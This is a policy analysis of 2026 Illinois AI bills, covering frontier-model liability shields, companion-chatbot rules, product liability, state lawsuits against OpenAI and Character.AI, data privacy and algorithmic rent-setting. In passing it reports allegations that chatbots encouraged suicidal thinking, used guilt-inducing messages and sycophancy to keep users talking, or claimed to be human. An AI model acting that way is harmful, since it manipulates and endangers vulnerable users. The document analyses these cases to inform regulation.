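SB 3444 would not have ordered any developer to publish anything. A company that published nothing would simply have had no protection. In a lawsuit against a developer, the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026) would have led a court through four steps:

1. **Is this a critical harm?** The harm has to reach the scale in the table, and a frontier model has to have caused or "materially enabled" it in one of two ways. Either someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model acted with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Ordinary law applies to everything else, including a chatbot's role in one person's suicide.
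2. **Did the developer cause the harm intentionally or recklessly?** If so, the shield is unavailable. The bill does not define recklessness, but in law it usually means knowing about a serious risk and disregarding it. Carelessness, which lawyers call negligence, is not enough.
3. **Did the developer publish its safety documents?** It must have published a protocol with a high-level summary of its testing, danger thresholds, safeguards and security, and followed that protocol before releasing the model. It must also have published a report at release that summarized the test results.
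4. **If it did not, does an exception apply?** A developer can skip the documents if it does not reasonably foresee any material difference between the new model and one it has already evaluated in a similar way. A developer that has a similar protocol also qualifies if it agrees to follow the European Union's safety rules, or if it lets a federal agency test its models and release information about the evaluations.

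The third step has a gap. A developer that runs the model itself has to describe in the protocol how it will monitor the model after release, but the shield depends only on what the developer did "prior to the release". A company that promised to watch for misuse and then didn't could apparently keep its protection.

The exceptions are also broad. Under a separate clause, a developer that complied with another state's "substantially similar" safety framework would count as complying with the Illinois act. A company that already followed California's law might have gained immunity in Illinois without doing anything new. A developer that used the EU or federal route would count as complying with the whole subsection, including the condition about recklessness. A court would probably have read this as covering only the documents, but a developer could have argued that it covered recklessness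 too.

OpenAI had sought similar routes before. In August 2025, Lehane wrote to California's governor about letting companies use international and federal frameworks to satisfy state law (*Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, 2025).

### A careless developer, with and without the shield

Suppose a company tests whether its new model will help people make chemical weapons, but only in English, while its competitors test in a dozen languages. Nobody at the company notices the gap. The company promises in its published protocol to test for chemical risks, without mentioning languages, and it does the tests it has described. An attacker then gets help from the model in another language and releases a toxic gas that kills or seriously injures 120 people.

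Under ordinary negligence law, the victims' families could sue the company. They would have to prove that it owed the victims a duty of care, that a reasonable developer would have tested in more languages, and that the lack of such testing contributed to the attack. They might well lose. The company would argue that the attacker was responsible and could have found the same help elsewhere. But the families could demand the company's internal records and, if they won or settled, receive compensation from a business able to pay it.

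SB 3444 would have ended the case much sooner. The attack involved a chemical weapon and harmed more than 100 people, and the model materially enabled it. The company had published its protocol and followed it. Nobody at the company knew about the gap, so it was careless but not reckless. The families would lose even if they could prove negligence. They could still sue the attacker, who would probably have little money.

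Small changes to the facts produce odd results. If the gas had harmed 99 people and done little damage to property, the shield would not apply, so the company could owe more for the smaller disaster. If the company had promised in its protocol to test in ten languages and had skipped nine, it would have lost the shield for breaking its promise, which gives developers a reason to promise less. If an engineer had warned managers about the gap and they had released the model anyway, a court might find them reckless. But the families might need evidence of that warning to keep their case from being dismissed, and they might not get it unless the case lasted long enough for them to demand the company's records.

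If SB 3261 or SB 3312 were in force instead, the families would have the same right to sue as they do now, and the company would have to report the attack to the state. Under SB 3261, the attorney general could also seek a fine by arguing that releasing the model had posed an unreasonable risk.

### Wisor and Niedermeyer testify

Scott Wisor is policy director of the Secure AI Project, which later helped shape SB 315, the bill that became law. Besides his claims about lawsuits over children's suicides and help for novices seeking biological weapons, he told the subcommittee that reports in the past year had linked multiple cyberattacks to advanced AI. He did not identify the families, companies or attacks in the remarks Cutinello quoted. He also said polling showed that most Illinoisans support AI regulation, especially to protect minors.

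If accurate, the three claims support different parts of the bills. The lawsuits are a reason to regulate chatbots, which SB 3312 and SB 3444 do not do. The claim about biological weapons supports the catastrophic risk provisions more directly, although a company's warning that its model "may" help a novice does not show that anyone has used it that way. The warning also shows that some developers were already publishing such findings without an Illinois law. According to the findings in SB 3261, the major developers had adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

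The cyberattacks give these bills the least support. Edly-Allen's bills treat a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight and the damage is very large. An attack that a criminal directed with AI as an assistant would usually fall outside that definition.

Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI's global affairs team testified for SB 3444. According to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), Niedermeyer said the federal government was well placed to lead on frontier safety because of its resources and expertise, but also saw a role for Illinois, California and New York in developing "aligned frameworks" that could create "a de facto national direction of travel".

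This argument for consistent state rules did not require a liability shield. Niedermeyer made the same distinction in written testimony to the Senate in May: "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444" (Transformer, quoted in Miller (2026), *It's just a bill*). Niedermeyer explained that OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to safety. The company had been "silent" on the shield, and some people had taken this as an endorsement.

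The explanation is only partly convincing. The routes through EU, federal and other states' rules fit OpenAI's stated interest in harmonization, as does the 2025 letter to California. But SB 3444's publishing requirements were conditions for getting the shield, so without it developers would have had no reason under the bill to publish anything. That makes it hard to support the rest of the bill while taking no position on the shield. In April, an OpenAI spokesperson had also told Wired that the company supported the bill's approach because it reduced the risk of serious harm while keeping the technology available, as Munis reported.

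A commenter on Miller's post offered a more ordinary explanation, that sponsors often file a bill with best-case language to leave room to negotiate. This is plausible, but it would also mean that somebody wanted the negotiations to start from immunity for careless developers.

### The arguments over the shield

The best case for SB 3444 is that developers would explain how they test their models, and in return one unforeseen disaster could not bankrupt them. This fits the request for incentives that TechNet's Catlin made at the hearings. Damages from a mass-casualty attack could exceed what any insurer would cover, and a company that feared such damages might withhold a useful model or remove abilities that doctors and chemists need. The attacker would often be the person mainly to blame. The bill would also have left developers liable for recklessness and for every smaller harm.

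Congress made a similar trade in the 1980s, when it limited lawsuits against makers of childhood vaccines to keep them in the market. But it also set up a fund, paid for by a tax on vaccines, that still compensates injured people without requiring them to prove fault. SB 3444 had no fund and no insurance requirement, so the victims of a careless developer would have had to bear their losses themselves.

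The bill would also have required very little of developers in return. They would have written their own protocols, and no regulator would have checked whether the tests were any good. The bill made it a violation to mislead the attorney general about a federal testing agreement but set no penalty. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked on bills to increase developers' liability, told Munis that this was "a very weak requirement" in exchange for "near total protection" from liability for extreme events.

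Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, criticized the fault standard. Lior said the law typically ignores the defendant's state of mind when an activity is highly dangerous. A company that uses explosives can be liable for an injury even if it took every reasonable precaution. SB 3444 would instead have made liability depend on recklessness, a higher bar than negligence. It is unsettled whether developing a frontier model belongs in the same legal category as blasting, so a court today might not accept Lior's comparison. But the shield would have mattered even if courts applied only ordinary negligence, as the chemical weapon example shows.

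The shield would also have covered cases in which a model, without meaningful human involvement, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. California took a very different approach in a 2025 measure, AB 316. According to a letter published by the University of San Diego (2025), the measure bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The letter argued that developers would otherwise have less reason to be careful.

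That argument about deterrence has limits, because the threat of a lawsuit gives a company with $1 billion in assets too little reason to prevent a $10 billion loss that it could not pay for. But this is a reason to add safety rules to liability, as SB 3261 and SB 3312 would have done, not to remove liability.

Anthropic came out against SB 3444 in the week after the hearings. Cesar Fernandez, who leads its work with state and local governments, told Munis that transparency laws should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". "All" overstates the bill's protection, which covered only the largest harms. But Anthropic also develops frontier models, so it was opposing a protection it could probably have used. It supported SB 3261 instead.

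Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, was harsher, calling SB 3444 a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time" in the Transformer report that Miller reproduced. *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, in the trade publication PPC Land, says the bill marked a change in OpenAI's approach, from mainly resisting restrictive bills to promoting a permissive one. Experts told Munis in April that the bill was unlikely to pass.

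### How the three bills ended

They were right. SB 3444 never received a vote, and the Illinois General Assembly record lists no co-sponsors. It went back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, after the Senate had extended the bill's deadline three times. It could in theory return before the legislative term ends in January 2027, but without OpenAI's support for its main provision.

SB 3312 went back to Assignments on the same day, although the Illinois General Assembly lists ten senators who signed on between April 10, the second day of the hearings, and May 14. SB 3261 had attracted seven co-sponsors in February, including the Republican Sue Rezin, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026).

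Edly-Allen then backed SB 315. She told Moore that the change resulted from "recommendations and red lines" in the negotiations, but did not say whose red lines they were. SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same title as SB 3312 and closely matches its definitions. It also shares a yearly outside audit with SB 3261, and Transformer treated SB 315 as a continuation of that bill. SB 315 left out the child protection duties, which remained in HB 4705, the House version of SB 3261. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had backed opposing bills in April, both endorsed SB 315 in May.

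## Chatbots, children and who pays for harm

The frontier model bills did little for a family whose child was harmed after months of talking to a chatbot, or for a customer who lost money because of a wrong answer. SB 3261 came closest to addressing such cases, but its child protection rules created no new right to sue. Six other bills on the April list dealt with these smaller and more common harms.

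| Bill | Main tool | Who could go to court |
|---|---|---|
| SB 3262 (Edly-Allen) | Limits on manipulative features in companion chatbots | Attorney general; injured users |
| SB 3384 (Ellman) | A protocol for users who mention suicide or self-harm | Attorney general |
| SB 3368 (Rezin) | No disclaiming of liability for a chatbot's answers; parental consent for companion chatbots | Injured people |
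| SB 3502 (Ventura) | Product liability rules for AI | Injured people and businesses |
| SB 2995 (Ventura) | Notice that a customer is dealing with a machine | Attorney general; consumers who suffer a loss |
| SB 3263 (Edly-Allen) | Hidden labels in AI-made images, video and audio | Attorney general |

### Rules for companion chatbots

SB 3262, the Illinois General Assembly's *Companion Artificial Intelligence Protection Act* (2026), would restrict three chatbot design features. The first is giving users praise or rewards on an unpredictable schedule, as a slot machine does, to keep them talking. The second is sending lonely or guilt-inducing messages when a user tries to leave. The third is having chatbots misrepresent themselves, for instance by claiming to be human. Adults could turn these features on, but companies could not offer them to minors. Cutinello reported that an adult's permission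 would lift the limits for a minor, but the bill contains no such exception.

Companies would also have to remind users that they were talking to AI. Text chats would need a permanent on-screen notice, and other formats, such as voice, would need a reminder at least every 30 minutes. An independent auditor would check each company's compliance every two years.

Sen. Laura Ellman, a Naperville Democrat, took a lighter approach in SB 3384, the *Artificial Intelligence Companion Model Safety Act* (2026), which would not restrict how companion chatbots are designed. A company would need a protocol for detecting suicidal statements and referring users to crisis services. At the start of a conversation and every three hours after that, it would also have to tell users that they were not talking to a human. The attorney general could seek up to $15,000 per day of violation, and the money would go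 to the state's 988 crisis line fund.

The bills differ most in what should happen after a user mentions suicide. SB 3384 would require the company to show a referral. SB 3262 would require it to interrupt the conversation immediately and offer a telephone hotline and a text line. Rezin's SB 3368 would require it to block the companion chatbot for at least 24 hours, or three days if the user is a minor, and show how to reach a crisis organization.

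A lockout would end a conversation that might be making things worse. It would also cut off a distressed person, who could then open another chatbot, and users might hide how they felt if they learned that being honest would lock them out. None of the three bills includes evidence for the response it prescribes.

The bills also define companion chatbots differently. SB 3384, the narrowest, covers only chatbots that remember past sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a personal dialogue, and it exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for research or technical help. SB 3262 presumes that any application that remembers past conversations with a user is a companion. SB 3368 counts professional relationships and those between strangers as "interpersonal", so it might cover an ordinary assistant with a memory.

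This matters because not all the lawsuits concern apps sold as companions. The parents of Adam Raine, a California 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and that it later encouraged his suicidal thinking. OpenAI could have argued that SB 3384 did not apply to ChatGPT. It would have found that harder to argue about SB 3262, as would the makers of coding tools that remember a programmer's preferences.

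Cutinello also described SB 3368 as requiring parental consent before a minor could use a chatbot. The bill's text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Response Liability Act* (2026), applies that rule only to companion chatbots. Companies would have to use "commercially reasonable and technically feasible methods" to find out which users were minors, and the attorney general would write rules on what that meant, taking a company's size and resources into account. If a company ignored the age and consent rules and a minor then committed self-harm, even partly because of the chatbot, the company would be strictly liable, meaning it would have to pay even if it had taken care in every other respect.

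### Age checks and social media

Companies can protect minors only if they know which users are minors, and two of the social media bills on the list also relied on age checks. Under Ellman's SB 3977, the *Children's Social Media Safety Act* (2026), the adult setting up a phone or computer would enter the user's age, and the operating system would then send each app one of four age ranges. The operating system would not have to verify the age entered, but an app with clear evidence of a different age would have to use that age instead. Platforms would need a parent's consent to show a minor a feed based on personal data, or to send notifications about it between midnight and 6 a.m. A House bill with the same short title, Illinois General Assembly's *HB5511* (2026), became law on July 31. Rezin's SB 4046, the *Social Media Age Restriction Act* (2026), would ban accounts for anyone aged 16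 or younger. A platform that did not fix a violation within 30 days would owe at least $1,000 per affected child per day.

Sen. Erica Harriss's bill on adult websites, Illinois General Assembly's *SB3945* (2026), had the strongest constitutional support, because the US Supreme Court had upheld a similar Texas law in June 2025, while judges have blocked several states' limits on minors' social media accounts. The other two bills dealt with the platforms themselves. Rezin's SB 3454, the *Better Social Media Feeds Act* (2026), would require platforms to disclose what determines the order of posts and to make their default feeds serve what users say they want in the long term, rather than attract clicks. Platforms would also have to exempt a group of users from design changes for at least 12 months and publish how that group compared with everyone else. Ventura's SB 3264, the *Online Safety Act*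 (2026), would require a cyberbullying policy and an online safety center. It would also ban design features that significantly extend the time minors spend on a service, a broader version of the limits that SB 3262 puts on companion chatbots.

### Notices and labels

Two of the six bills aimed to prevent deception. Illinois General Assembly's *SB2995* (2026) would bar a business from using AI to communicate with consumers in a way that might lead a reasonable person to think the AI was human, unless the business gave clear notice. It would also require the business to let customers reach a person during business hours at no charge. The Illinois Senate Democrats said this would apply to chat, phone, email and drive-through service.

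Another, broader clause requires notice whenever a business uses AI "to sell or offer to sell goods or services". Read literally, this could cover an online shop that uses AI to choose which shoes to recommend, even though no shopper would mistake the recommendations for a conversation. Ventura's later SB 317, a simpler notice bill for chat windows, passed the Senate, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Ventura legislation requiring human interaction transparency for AI chatbots*.

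SB 3263, the *Artificial Intelligence Provenance Data Act* (2026), would require providers of AI tools with more than a million monthly users to embed a machine-readable label in every image, video or audio clip their systems made. The label would record the provider, the system, the time and a unique identifier. Providers would also have to offer the public a free tool for reading the labels. Large platforms would have to show users when a label was present and could not knowingly remove it. New cameras and phones would label genuine recordings by default, though their owners could turn this off.

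The bill closely follows California's AI Transparency Act, with the same user threshold and $5,000 maximum penalty. But it would have applied to new cameras from January 2027, a year before California's rule. This is a small example of the mismatches that TechNet's Catlin complained about.

Labels help only if they stay on the content, so SB 3263 would require them to be very hard to remove "to the extent technically feasible". But a person can get around the label by photographing a screen, and someone who downloads a model can delete the code that adds it. To address downloads, the bill would forbid websites to knowingly offer models that do not label their output, which might push such models onto foreign sites. The bill would not require labels on text, so it would not help with a chatbot's written advice. It returned to the Assignments Committee on May 22 (Illinois General Assembly,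 *SB3263*, 2026).

### A wrong answer that costs $80,000

At the hearings, senators complained that terms of service let chatbot companies escape liability for bad information. According to Schweikert, Rezin said companies should not be able to "hide behind a computer algorithm" and must answer for AI advice that injures people or wipes out their savings. The senators were partly right, but terms of service are not the only obstacle to holding companies liable in Illinois.

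Suppose a retired teacher in Peoria asks a general-purpose chatbot where to put her $80,000 in savings. It recommends a high-interest account and wrongly tells her that federal deposit insurance covers it. The firm offering the account collapses, and she loses all the money. When she signed up for the chatbot, she accepted terms stating that its answers may be wrong and are not financial advice, and that the company providing the chatbot is not liable for losses.

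To win a claim of **ordinary negligence**, she would have to prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused her loss. The company would rely on its terms. Illinois courts often enforce a clear waiver between an adult and a business, though they read it narrowly and sometimes refuse on grounds of public policy. Warnings can also help a company show that a user should have known better. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely linked him to embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had displayed warnings that it could be wrong.

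She would face a second problem even if the waiver failed. In a 1982 case about a cracked grain tank, the Illinois Supreme Court held that people generally cannot recover purely financial losses through negligence or product liability claims. It made an exception for businesses that supply information to guide others in their business transactions. Her lawyer would argue that this exception covers the chatbot company. The company would answer that it sells a general tool and that a retiree's savings account is not a business transaction.

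**Product liability.** Under the ordinary Illinois rule, a manufacturer can be liable for an unreasonably dangerous product even if the manufacturer was careful. The teacher would have to show that the chatbot was such a product when it left the company's control and that the defect caused her loss. The company would argue that an answer is not a product, and her claim would probably fail anyway under the rule on financial losses.

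Ventura's SB 3502, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), would remove both objections by treating generative AI as a product and counting financial injury as harm. The bill does not impose strict liability, the standard people often associate with product liability, so the teacher would still have to prove a lack of reasonable care. She would also have to show that the company knew or should have known of the danger, and that a practical alternative design would have reduced the risk without making the chatbot much less useful. She might argue that the chatbot should have checked the government's public list of insured banks before vouching for the account.

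Under the bill, she could recover 30% of her loss, or $24,000, even if a jury found her 70% responsible for trusting the chatbot. The usual Illinois rule is that a plaintiff who is more than half to blame recovers nothing.

SB 3502 also has serious drafting problems. It joins failures of design, warning and warranty with "and", so a literal reading would require an injured user to prove all three. She would also have to prove that the developer "accounted for" foreseeable uses of its system, which is the opposite of what she would want to show. Judges might read past these mistakes, but defense lawyers would raise them. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB5044* (2026), a House bill, was much simpler and tougher. It would make a chatbot provider liable for injuries to users "regardless of whether" it had exercised all reasonable care, but the bill had already gone back to the House Rules Committee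 on March 27.

Rezin's bill, SB 3368, would stop a company from avoiding liability by relying on its terms of service or on a notice that the user was dealing with a machine. After a user reported a loss, the company would have 30 days to correct the information and "substantially or completely" cure the harm. If it repaid the user in that time, it would owe nothing more. The company would not have this option if the bad information caused bodily harm.

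The bill is less clear about what happens if the company refuses to pay. It provides that a company "may not disclaim liability", which could mean only that a disclaimer can't defeat a claim that exists under other law. The teacher would then have to rely on negligence again and would face the rule on financial losses. Rezin seems to have intended more than that, and the repayment clause makes more sense if the bill itself creates liability, but a court would have to decide which reading is correct.

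The bill may not cover her chatbot. The section on financial loss applies to chatbots that stand in for a human representative or otherwise act as the company's agent. A bank's customer service chatbot clearly fits, and the bank would be responsible even if it had licensed the model from someone else, since the bill excludes developers that only license their technology. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal similarly made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. It is less clear whether a general-purpose assistant is its developer's agent in the same sense.

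SB 3368 went back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026).

### Products, ideas and the First Amendment

Ramakrishnan had told the senators that suits under tort law, which lets people seek compensation for harm, would not be enough "as these systems become more powerful". The teacher's case shows one gap that a statute could close. Bethany Abbate, director of AI policy at the Software and Information Industry Association, argued that SB 3502 would close it the wrong way.

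Cutinello reported that Abbate objected to the product framework because AI constantly changes and responds to what people type. This is a difficulty for SB 3502, which applies its standard to a design as it was when "the product left the developer's control". A chatbot that runs on its developer's computers never leaves that control, and the developer may change it every week. Two users can also get different answers to the same question.

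A chatbot can still be judged, because the company decides which version to release and can keep records of it. Carmakers now change the software in cars they have already sold, and people still regard those cars as products. Frequent updates also make it easier for an AI company to fix a defect once it knows about one. Speaking more broadly about the speed of change, Ventura told the subcommittee that without guardrails "we are effectively beta testing powerful systems on the entire public".

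Abbate objected that liability for the ideas AI produces "would undoubtedly violate the First Amendment" by restricting the public's right to receive information. Some older law supports this argument. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled against two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. The court held that product liability law covers a book as a physical object but not the ideas in it.

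The best-known ruling in a chatbot suicide case came in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI. Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, partly on First Amendment grounds. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of it proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. She also wrote that she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

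So "undoubtedly" was too strong, at least for SB 3502 as a whole. A company's decision not to check ages, or to have a chatbot plead with a child not to log off, is a design choice under Conway's approach. This makes SB 3262 easier to defend than SB 3368, which bases liability on whether an answer was wrong or harmful. The teacher's claim is also harder to defend, because her complaint is about what the chatbot told her.

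Even then, the First Amendment does not protect all false or harmful speech. People can already sue over fraud, defamation and bad professional advice. But the Supreme Court has been wary of liability without fault, and in 1974 it barred states from imposing it in defamation cases. SB 3502, which requires proof of carelessness, therefore stands a better chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge than HB 5044, which imposes strict liability.

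The Florida ruling has limited weight. Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and the decision does not bind courts in Illinois. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so the case would not reach a jury or an appeals court. Rezin mentioned such settlements at the April hearing as evidence of harm. Settlements compensate families but leave it unclear whether the next family would win in court, which is a good reason for a legislature to write the rule itself.

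SB 3262 also states that Section 230, the 1996 federal provision that generally protects online services from liability for content other people post, is no defense to suits over violations of the bill. A state cannot cancel a federal immunity, so the clause would matter only if Section 230 did not cover text written by a company's own chatbot. Courts have not settled whether it does.

Congress could also change the rules through the AI LEAD Act, which would let people bring product liability claims against AI developers in federal court. Illinois's senior US senator, Dick Durbin, and the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley introduced the bill in 2025. The law firm Leake & Andersson pointed out in *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* that Trump's December order does not address liability for harm from AI products, under either that bill or state law, so it is uncertain whether the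 administration would consider a law like SB 3502 one of the burdens it wants to remove.

### Where the lawsuits stand

By the autumn of 2026, state governments as well as families had gone to court. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, accusing them of marketing ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) called it the first such suit by a state. Later that month, The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026) reported that New York had subpoenaed the company as part of a multistate investigation.

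Eight more states sued on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Illinois was not among them. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states filed separately in their own courts, but that they share lawyers and large parts of their complaints are identical. It also describes five new private suits. Oregon sued on November 17, asking for stronger safeguards and at least $2 billion, according to *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (OPB, 2026).

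The October suits rely on consumer protection laws, which let the states avoid some of the problems the teacher would face. The states allege that OpenAI misled the public about ChatGPT's safety and designed it to be overly agreeable so that users would trust it and keep talking. They want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some have also asked for limits on developing self-improving AI unless the company can show that the AI is aligned with human values. That is an ambitious request under a consumer protection law, and none of the six Illinois bills contains anything similar.

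OpenAI replied that it had built protections for teenagers and wanted policies that covered the whole industry, "not just one company" (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). It added that teens spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. Even with that average, a small number may spend hours on it, and the suicide cases concern those teens. The states had reason to think that such suits could work, because in August Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over children's safety on Facebook and Instagram, and to stronger protections on both.

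In August 2025, Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul helped lead 44 attorneys general in warning OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and nine other companies about sexual conversations between chatbots and children, according to his office's *Attorney General Raoul Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025). Illinois was also one of several states that investigated Character.AI after Garcia's lawsuit.

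On the day the eight states sued OpenAI, Raoul joined 39 other attorneys general in a different court to ask for protections in any sale of Character Technologies, which had gone into bankruptcy, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company stored private conversations about users' mental health and relationships, including some with children. It had voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features, but the states warned that a buyer could lift those restrictions. A law like SB 3262 would have applied to the buyer as well.

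The bankruptcy also limits how much people can collect by suing. People with injury claims against a bankrupt company are usually paid after its secured lenders and share what remains with other creditors. Neither SB 3368 nor SB 3502 would have required chatbot companies to carry insurance, so a family could win its case and still collect very little.

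## Personal data, prices set by algorithm, and AI at work, in clinics and in schools

A chatbot company that goes bankrupt may be able to sell its users' private conversations along with its other assets. SB 2875 and SB 3890, the broadest privacy bills on the April list, would let people stop companies from selling their data, but neither bill counts a transfer in a merger or bankruptcy as a sale. Users could protect themselves only by asking the company to delete their data before the transfer. SB 3180, a much shorter bill on AI and personal data, would require a user's written consent before the company gave the data to anyone else, with no exception for bankruptcy.

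### Rights over personal data

Sen. Laura Murphy's SB 2875, the *Illinois Consumer Data Privacy Act* (2026), and Ventura's SB 3890, the *Illinois Data Privacy Protection Act* (2026), are nearly identical for most of their length. The Illinois Senate Democrats described Ventura's bill as modeled on laws in Minnesota and California. Murphy's bill also borrows from Minnesota law, and its exemptions refer to people "licensed under chapter 56", Minnesota's chapter on regulated loans.

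Under either bill, a consumer could find out what kinds of data a company held, correct or delete the data, take a copy to a competitor, and get a list of the third parties that had received it. The company would normally have 45 days to respond. It could collect only the data it reasonably needed for the purposes it had disclosed.

The company could use most data without asking first, but people could opt out of targeted advertising, the sale of their data, and profiling that feeds into important automated decisions. The company would need consent in advance to use sensitive data, such as health conditions, religion, immigration status, fingerprints and precise location. It would also need consent to sell the data of users it knew to be between 13 and 16, or to use their data for targeted advertising.

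| | SB 2875 | SB 3890 | SB 3180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Businesses with data on 100,000 Illinois consumers, or on 25,000 if data sales bring in over 25% of revenue | Same as SB 2875, plus data brokers | Anyone who offers AI to people in Illinois |
| Opt-out or consent | Opt-out for most data; consent for sensitive data | Same as SB 2875 | Consent for some AI training and for any disclosure to third parties |
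| Profiling | Right to opt out, learn the reason for a decision and challenge it | Same as SB 2875 | No rule |
| Who could go to court | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general; users |
| Money at stake | Up to $7,500 per violation | Same as SB 2875, with separate penalties for brokers | $1,000 for negligence, $5,000 for intent or recklessness, or actual losses if greater |

A browser setting could send the opt-out automatically to every website a person visited. The Illinois Senate Democrats said SB 3890 would create such a mechanism "for the use of their data for AI", but the bill's text applies it only to targeted advertising and data sales. Someone who objected to profiling would have to contact each company separately. The Illinois General Assembly's text of Sen. Steve Stadelman's SB 3603 applies the automatic signal only to targeted advertising.

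Under the rules on profiling, if a score produced by software contributed to a consumer being refused housing, for example, the consumer could ask for the reason, see the data and learn what might have changed the result. If the data was wrong, the company would have to correct it and reconsider the decision.

But the exemptions cover most of the decisions that people would want to challenge. Neither bill protects people as job applicants or employees, and both exempt banks, insurers, patient records, and credit reporting that federal law already covers. These provisions would mainly help people whom a large landlord, a private college or an online seller had scored with its own data.

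SB 3890 would regulate data brokers, companies that sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Most people have never heard of the brokers that hold their data, so they cannot ask them to delete it. Ventura's bill would make brokers register with the attorney general every year, and a consumer could then tell all of them to delete their data with one request. From August 2027, brokers would have to check for new requests at least every 45 days and keep deleting any data they later acquired about people who had made requests. The penalty for failing to register would be $200 a day, or $73,000 a year, which a large broker might prefer to pay rather than register.

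### Consent to train AI

SB 3180, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Data Privacy Act* (2026), would give a company two ways to comply. It could turn off training on users' data by default and let users turn it on, or it could leave training on if it got written consent before training on the data and keeping it "indefinitely".

The second option has a large loophole. A company that promised to delete its training data after 20 years would not be keeping it indefinitely, so it could apparently train on users' conversations without asking them. The bill also does not address the model itself, which would retain what it learned from a conversation even after the company deleted the conversation from its files.

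The rule on disclosure has the opposite problem. Suppose a furniture store puts a chatbot on its website and pays an AI company to run the underlying model. Every customer's message goes to that AI company, a third party, so the store would need written consent before a customer could ask a question. SB 2875 and SB 3890 avoid this by not treating a contractor that processes data on a company's behalf as a third party. SB 3180 has no such exception and no minimum size for the businesses it covers. If 10,000 customers used the chatbot, a negligent store could owe $10 million.

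The state's 2008 biometric law sets the same damages, and it shows both what private suits can achieve and why businesses fear them. Under SB 2875 and SB 3890, only the attorney general could sue, and until 2028 the office would first have to send a warning and give the company 30 days to fix the problem. A company could ignore deletion requests until it received a warning, then comply without paying anything. The attorney general would also have to choose among complaints from the whole state.

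The trade group CCIA (2026) told the subcommittee in a letter of April 8 that it supported comprehensive privacy legislation but did not want individuals to enforce the law through lawsuits. When senators removed the right to sue from SB 340, the privacy bill in their May package, CCIA (2026) called the change "meaningful progress", though it still objected to the bill's limits on processing data.

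### Health data and brain data

Sen. Celina Villanueva's SB 2273 would restrict the collection, sharing and storage of health data to specified circumstances. It would also ban the sale of a person's health data without their authorization, according to a summary by the bill tracker BillTrack50. A state law could make the most difference for apps in which people record their periods, moods or medication, because the federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers doctors, hospitals and insurers but not most of these apps.

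The Illinois Health and Hospital Association (IHA) warned in *Testimony AI Bills* (2026) about duplicate or conflicting duties for providers that already face strict rules. It discussed SB 2273 together with SB 2875 and SB 3890. The two broad bills are less of a concern for hospitals because they exempt patient records and other information that HIPAA protects.

Ventura's SB 2994 deals with neural data, which some headbands and sleep trackers collect by measuring electrical activity in the brain. The Illinois Senate Democrats said it would stop companies from exploiting this data without meaningful consent. The bill's short title, "Genetic Privacy–Neurotech", suggests it would extend the state's law on genetic information, under which people can sue.

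### How software can raise rents without a meeting

Landlords who meet and agree to raise rents break antitrust law. Rent-setting software can produce a similar result without any meeting. In a hypothetical example, two neighboring buildings, Oak Court and Elm Court, have 100 apartments each and different owners. The table shows each building's monthly income at different rents.

| Monthly rent | Oak Court | Elm Court |
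|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1,500 | 95 rented, $142,500 | 95 rented, $142,500 |
| Oak charges $1,650, Elm charges $1,500 | 82 rented, $135,300 | 100 rented, $150,000 |
| Both charge $1,650 | 90 rented, $148,500 | 90 rented, $148,500 |

If only Oak's owner raises the rent, tenants move across the street and the building loses $7,200 a month. The same is true for Elm. Competition therefore keeps both rents at $1,500, although each owner would earn $6,000 more if both charged $1,650.

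Now suppose both owners subscribe to the same software. Each sends the vendor its actual rents, vacancies and lease dates, which competitors would normally keep from each other. The program combines the data, calculates that the two buildings together would earn more at the higher rent of $1,650, and recommends it to both. Each manager sees only the recommended rent and accepts it. The owners have never spoken, but 180 households pay $150 more a month and 10 others have to live somewhere else.

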